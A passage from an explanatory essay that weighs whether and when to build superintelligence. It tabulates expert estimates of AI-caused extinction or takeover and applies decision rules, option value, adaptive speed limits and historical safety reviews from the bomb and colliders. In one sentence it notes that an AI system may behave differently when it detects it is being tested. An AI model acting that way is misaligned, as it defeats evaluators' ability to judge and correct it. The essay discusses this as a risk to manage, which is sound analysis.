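| Sceptics in a joint forecasting project | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | Forecasts and long discussion |
| Median expert on the 2026 panel | AI kills over a tenth of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Survey of conditional forecasts |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% | Survey |
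| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | 10% | Personal judgement |
| Dario Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% | Personal judgement |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% | Personal judgement |
| Three Swedish mathematicians, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of control before 2050 | 60–80% | Newspaper survey |
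| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Superintelligence built with present methods kills everyone | over 95% | Argument from premises |

The estimates by Amodei and Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, come from quotations collected by Scher and colleagues. The mathematicians took part in a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, which Omni describes in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others in that survey thought the risk was low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

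Computer scientists already disagreed about this risk in the early 1970s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll from that time in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked them about an eventual machine takeover. About half called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. In Müller and Bostrom's own survey of 2012–13, highly cited AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI at 8 percent on average, while people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence put it at 24 percent.

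### Judgements, not frequencies

An insurer who gives a driver a 5 percent chance of an accident this year has counted accidents among similar drivers. A 5 percent estimate of catastrophe from superintelligence expresses how strongly someone believes it will happen, and there is no record of past cases to check it against. Hinton acknowledged this when he gave his 10 percent estimate, saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

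The answers depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate before the talks was 50.5 percent, while researchers asked almost the same question gave a median of 5 percent. People who attend an event about human extinction are more likely to be worried about it already. Similarly, people who are unusually hopeful about AI may be more likely to choose a career in it.

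Small changes in the question can also change the estimate. In a 2023 post, Paul Christiano gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 percent chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow have ruined its future by then. Any of the three would be roughly right as his chance of "doom," but lists of famous people's estimates usually include only the 46 percent.

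More discussion doesn't necessarily resolve disagreement about the odds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people discussed their disagreement, most of them for dozens of hours. They apparently understood each other, but the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, about 170 times lower.

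Outsiders also cannot learn much from safety researchers' alarm at METR's report on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that most people cannot judge how convincing the report is, because Anthropic withheld the key evidence.

A company that goes ahead is treating the risk as small enough, even if it refuses to put a number on it. It makes more sense to ask how large the risk would have to be to change the decision.

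### Four rules for one choice

This example uses invented numbers to compare pushing now, waiting twenty years and never building superintelligence. Superintelligence might be safe to build now, safe only after preparation, or impossible to make safe. An existential catastrophe is worth 0, a successful push now 100, and a world that never builds superintelligence 40. Success after a wait is worth 90, because many people would die in the meantime. If superintelligence cannot be made safe, the people who waited discover this half the time and stop, which is worth 40. The other half of the time they go ahead and cause a catastrophe, so waiting is worth 20 on average in this case.

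| Choice | Safe now | Safe after preparation | Never safe | Expected value | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 90 |
| Wait | 90 | 90 | 20 | 83 | 20 | 20 |
| Never | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. With a 70 percent chance that superintelligence is safe now, a 20 percent chance that it is safe only after preparation and a 10 percent chance that it is never safe, waiting has the highest expected value. Maximin means disregarding the probabilities and choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, which is never building it. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. That option is waiting, which could fall short by at most 20 points.

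Decision rules that ignore probabilities, though attractive when nobody knows the odds, depend on which possibilities someone lists. A fourth possibility might be that a pandemic will destroy humanity within twenty years unless a superintelligence stops it, and that a superintelligence built now would be safe. In that case, pushing is worth 100, while waiting and never building are each worth 0. Maximin no longer favors any option, because all three now have a worst outcome of 0. The largest regret from waiting or never building rises to 100, so minimax regret now recommends pushing. Both changes occur even if the pandemic has only a one in a million chance, which would hardly change the expected values.

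The precautionary principle has the same difficulty. Under its mild form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing affordable protection against serious harm. Almost anyone can accept that, but it doesn't settle which of the three options to choose. A stricter version forbids any action that might cause a catastrophe until someone proves it safe. That rules out a push, but it also rules out waiting, because nobody can prove that people won't die from a threat that superintelligence would have prevented. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strict precaution in general, since regulating and not regulating both carry risks.

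The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to save the principle in 2006 by narrowing it. In his version, people should play safe when they have no reliable probabilities, when the bad outcomes of the bolder choices are intolerable, and when they care little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees. A push for the Singularity clearly meets the second condition. The argument over lives lost by waiting is about whether it meets the third, since the gains could include cures for most diseases. The cautious choice also guarantees little while nuclear weapons and engineered diseases exist.

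The remaining option is to calculate expected value over a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose preparation could halve the danger in the table. Waiting is then better than pushing if the risk of pushing now is above about 15 percent. If success after a wait were worth 98 instead of 90, as someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival might think, waiting would be better at any risk above about 3 percent. Someone who accepts the 2023 median of 5 percent could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on how much value they think delay would lose. At Yudkowsky's estimate, that loss hardly matters, and at the sceptics' 0.12 percent, pushing is better in both cases.

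### Keeping the choice open

Waiting usually lets people try to trigger a Singularity later, a choice they may permanently lose if they try now and fail. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later with better information.

Suppose a push has a 75 percent chance of being harmless and a 25 percent chance of carrying an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, for an overall risk of 20 percent. On the scale above, pushing now is worth 80. If people could find out in a few years which case they were in, they would push in the harmless case and give up in the dangerous one, which is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 40, or 85. Being able to decide later adds 5 points, so waiting is better if the delay loses fewer than that.

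The gain from waiting to learn more disappears if people would trigger a Singularity regardless of what they learned. A company that plans to study the risks for a year and then launch whatever it finds accepts the delay without gaining the option to cancel.

Waiting can also close options. A temporary ban might become permanent, or a war might destroy the industry that makes advanced chips. In the example, waiting is not worthwhile if it carries more than an 11 percent chance of losing superintelligence for good, even if the delay does no other harm. If a rival might push first, and its push would carry a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, waiting is better only while the chance of the rival pushing first is below one in three. A ban could also become harder to enforce over time as algorithms improve.

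A company that starts automating its research to trigger a Singularity can still stop after one or two rounds if it sees something alarming, and it would have learned things that nobody could have discovered by waiting. The danger is that it might not recognise its last chance to stop.

### Speed limits that move with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits*, a 2026 paper by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, models a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may turn out good or bad. The company cannot scale back down. Scaling up teaches people about the technology but exposes them to any harm it causes. Waiting also teaches them something, for instance when a side effect takes years to appear, but it delays the benefits.

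The company is more willing to gamble than society because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. It may also know more than the regulator, who cannot be sure what the company knows or wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result across all the possibilities for what the company knows and how willing it is to gamble. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, based only on its own information, and forbids the company to go further. It updates the limit as new evidence arrives.

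A simplified example shows why the regulator needs to worry only about the company going too fast, and can leave it free to go slower. Society gains 10 if the technology is good and loses 10 if it is bad, so it should go ahead if the chance of a good outcome is above one half. The company gains the same 10 but loses only 2, so it would go ahead at any chance above one in six. If the company stops before it reaches the limit, it must believe the chance is below one in six, and society would want to stop too.

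They also show that, among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that a regulator would always have reason to keep. Another such policy might reward the company for going all the way to the limit. The regulator would later want to withdraw the reward, because without it the company would sometimes stop sooner, and society would be better off.

This result is useful for governments that don't trust AI companies, but the regulator still has to start with some probability that the technology is bad in order to calculate the limit. A regulator who starts at 0.12 percent and one who starts at 95 percent would set very different limits, and each would be optimal given the starting probability. The model also assumes that there is a single company, with no rival that could overtake it, and that the limit is always enforced. Gan makes a related point about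 the rules for pacing. If a government fixes each company's use of computing power, it fixes the date on which AI reaches a given ability, but the danger can vary. If it caps the danger, the date can vary instead, so some uncertainty remains either way.

The proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one sets a speed limit, but the limit is not yet adaptive. To fit the theory, the wait would have to get longer after an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face and shorter after reassuring results. In June, a month before the attack, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

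### When the argument itself is wrong

Careful arguments sometimes give very low probabilities of disaster. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a probability holds only if the argument is sound. Its premises could be false, or its author could have made a mistake in the calculation. The full risk is therefore

risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(flawed) × risk if flawed

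Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe from deliberately triggering a Singularity at 1 percent. People are 80 percent confident in the argument, and without it they would put the risk at 30 percent. The full risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30, or 6.8 percent. Six points of that come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If a refined calculation lowered the argument's estimate to 0.01 percent, the full risk would still be about 6 percent. An independent check of the reasoning would help more than a more precise estimate.

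The same correction applies to arguments for near-certain doom. If an argument puts the risk at 99 percent, and confidence in it is again 80 percent, the full risk is 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 30, or about 85 percent. Someone who trusts the argument only 20 percent gets about 44 percent. Both figures are still far above any level at which pushing was better in the examples above, so someone who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong can still have good reason to oppose a push.

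Both sides tend to forget that even if the argument for doom fails, superintelligence could cause a catastrophe for other reasons. If each of the argument's five premises has a 90 percent chance of being true, the whole argument is 59 percent likely to be sound. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent when the argument isn't sound, the total risk is about 63 percent. But that 10 percent is another judgement, and including it shows how much the total depends on it without making it more reliable.

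### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Scientists have twice had to decide whether to run an experiment that might conceivably destroy the world. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists at Berkeley to plan the atomic bomb. Edward Teller raised the possibility that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the globe. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely, but Oppenheimer was worried enough to consult Arthur Compton, who led this part of the project.

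The physicists had to compare the energy released by fusing nitrogen with the energy hot gas loses as radiation, because the reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. The surviving report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, a year after the first test. It found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature, even if nitrogen was much more reactive than anyone expected. The margin was smallest at a temperature that no planned bomb could produce in a large enough volume of air, and even there the losses were 1.6 times the gains. The report nevertheless called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

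The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and wrote in 1959 that he would have abandoned the bomb if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people in the world, that threshold amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe later objected that nobody had calculated such a chance, because the physics made ignition impossible rather than improbable. The threshold may therefore be a simplification, but it shows what Compton, or at least Buck, considered tolerable. Compton also told Buck that he would rather accept Nazi rule than risk ending humanity, so even with Nazi Germany as the rival, he thought there was a level of risk at which America should let it go first.

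A few scientists and officials made the decision in secret, and the public learned of the question only after the war. They were right about the atmosphere, but even excellent physicists with good equations can leave something out. In 1954, weapons designers from the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

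### How laboratories reviewed their colliders

In 1999, some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory's director appointed four physicists to examine the danger. Besides theoretical arguments, they relied on the fact that high-energy cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

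Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used similar evidence to put the risk of a strangelet disaster below 1 in 50 million. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that this limit still allowed up to 120 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. He argued that to be consistent with the rules for radiation, the risk would have to be below about one in a thousand trillion a year. No authority had set a threshold in advance, so the reviewers decided for themselves how much risk was acceptable.

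CERN's own 2008 review of its Large Hadron Collider estimated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's experimental programmes. Earth's survival didn't fully settle the question, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the planet at nearly the speed of light, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Two physicists resolved this by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap even fast black holes and have survived for a very long time. The reviewers gave no probability and concluded that there was no basis for concern.

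The reviewers were physicists, and several of them worked for CERN, the laboratory whose machine they were judging. But they published their reasoning, outsiders could check it, and an independent committee endorsed it. CERN also answers to a council of European governments, which had approved and paid for the machine.

No comparable calculation exists for a push for superintelligence. The bomb's designers knew which quantities mattered and could put a limit on each, but researchers don't know what they would have to measure, or what limit it would have to stay below, for a superintelligence to be safe. They also have no natural evidence like the cosmic rays that have struck the Moon without destroying it. Tests are less reliable too, because an AI system, unlike nitrogen, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Even a careful review of the safety case could therefore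 depend more on a judgment about the system's dispositions than on a calculation.

The accepted level of risk is different too. Hinton's 10 percent is more than 30,000 times Compton's threshold. Supporters of a push can fairly reply that a Singularity could bring benefits that a collider couldn't, such as a cure for cancer, and that greater benefits might justify more risk. That would explain some of the difference, but somebody would still have to decide that the benefits justified this much more risk.

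### Who has the standing to decide

AI researchers know more than most people about how likely a deliberate attempt to trigger a Singularity is to go wrong, but they have no special authority on how much risk other people should accept. An expert who calls a risk "acceptable" is judging both how large it is and whether people should take it, which makes the two questions easy to confuse.

Experts are also more optimistic about AI than the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Experts may be better informed, but many of them earn their living from AI. The 272 experts in the study *Prioritizing risks from AI* considered AI developers and governments most responsible for the dangers,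 and users and the public most exposed to them.

AI companies currently decide whether to try to trigger a Singularity, within limits that governments have only begun to set. Their boards have the best information but also the most to gain from trying, and outside evaluators depend on the companies for access. A board could reasonably risk its shareholders' money, but it would need a different kind of permission to risk the lives of the public, which no company has asked for.

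Elected governments have a better claim to decide, and in principle they can force companies to disclose evidence. The public's wishes are fairly clear in America, where CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people want AI development to slow down but not stop. The researchers in the Cybernews poll leaned the same way. Nearly 40 percent wanted slower development of the most powerful models, about 16 percent wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter wanted to keep the present pace. Neither poll asked whether people would approve a deliberate push at a stated risk, which is the decision they would face.

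A government that banned superintelligence would also be deciding for people in other countries, including patients the technology might have saved. But voters could reverse a ban, while a push to build superintelligence might leave nobody able to reverse it, so a ban needs less prior agreement. Even an elected government represents too few people to approve a push. An American president who did so would be accepting the risk on behalf of about 23 foreigners for every American. A joint decision by the United States and China would still leave out nearly four-fifths of humanity.
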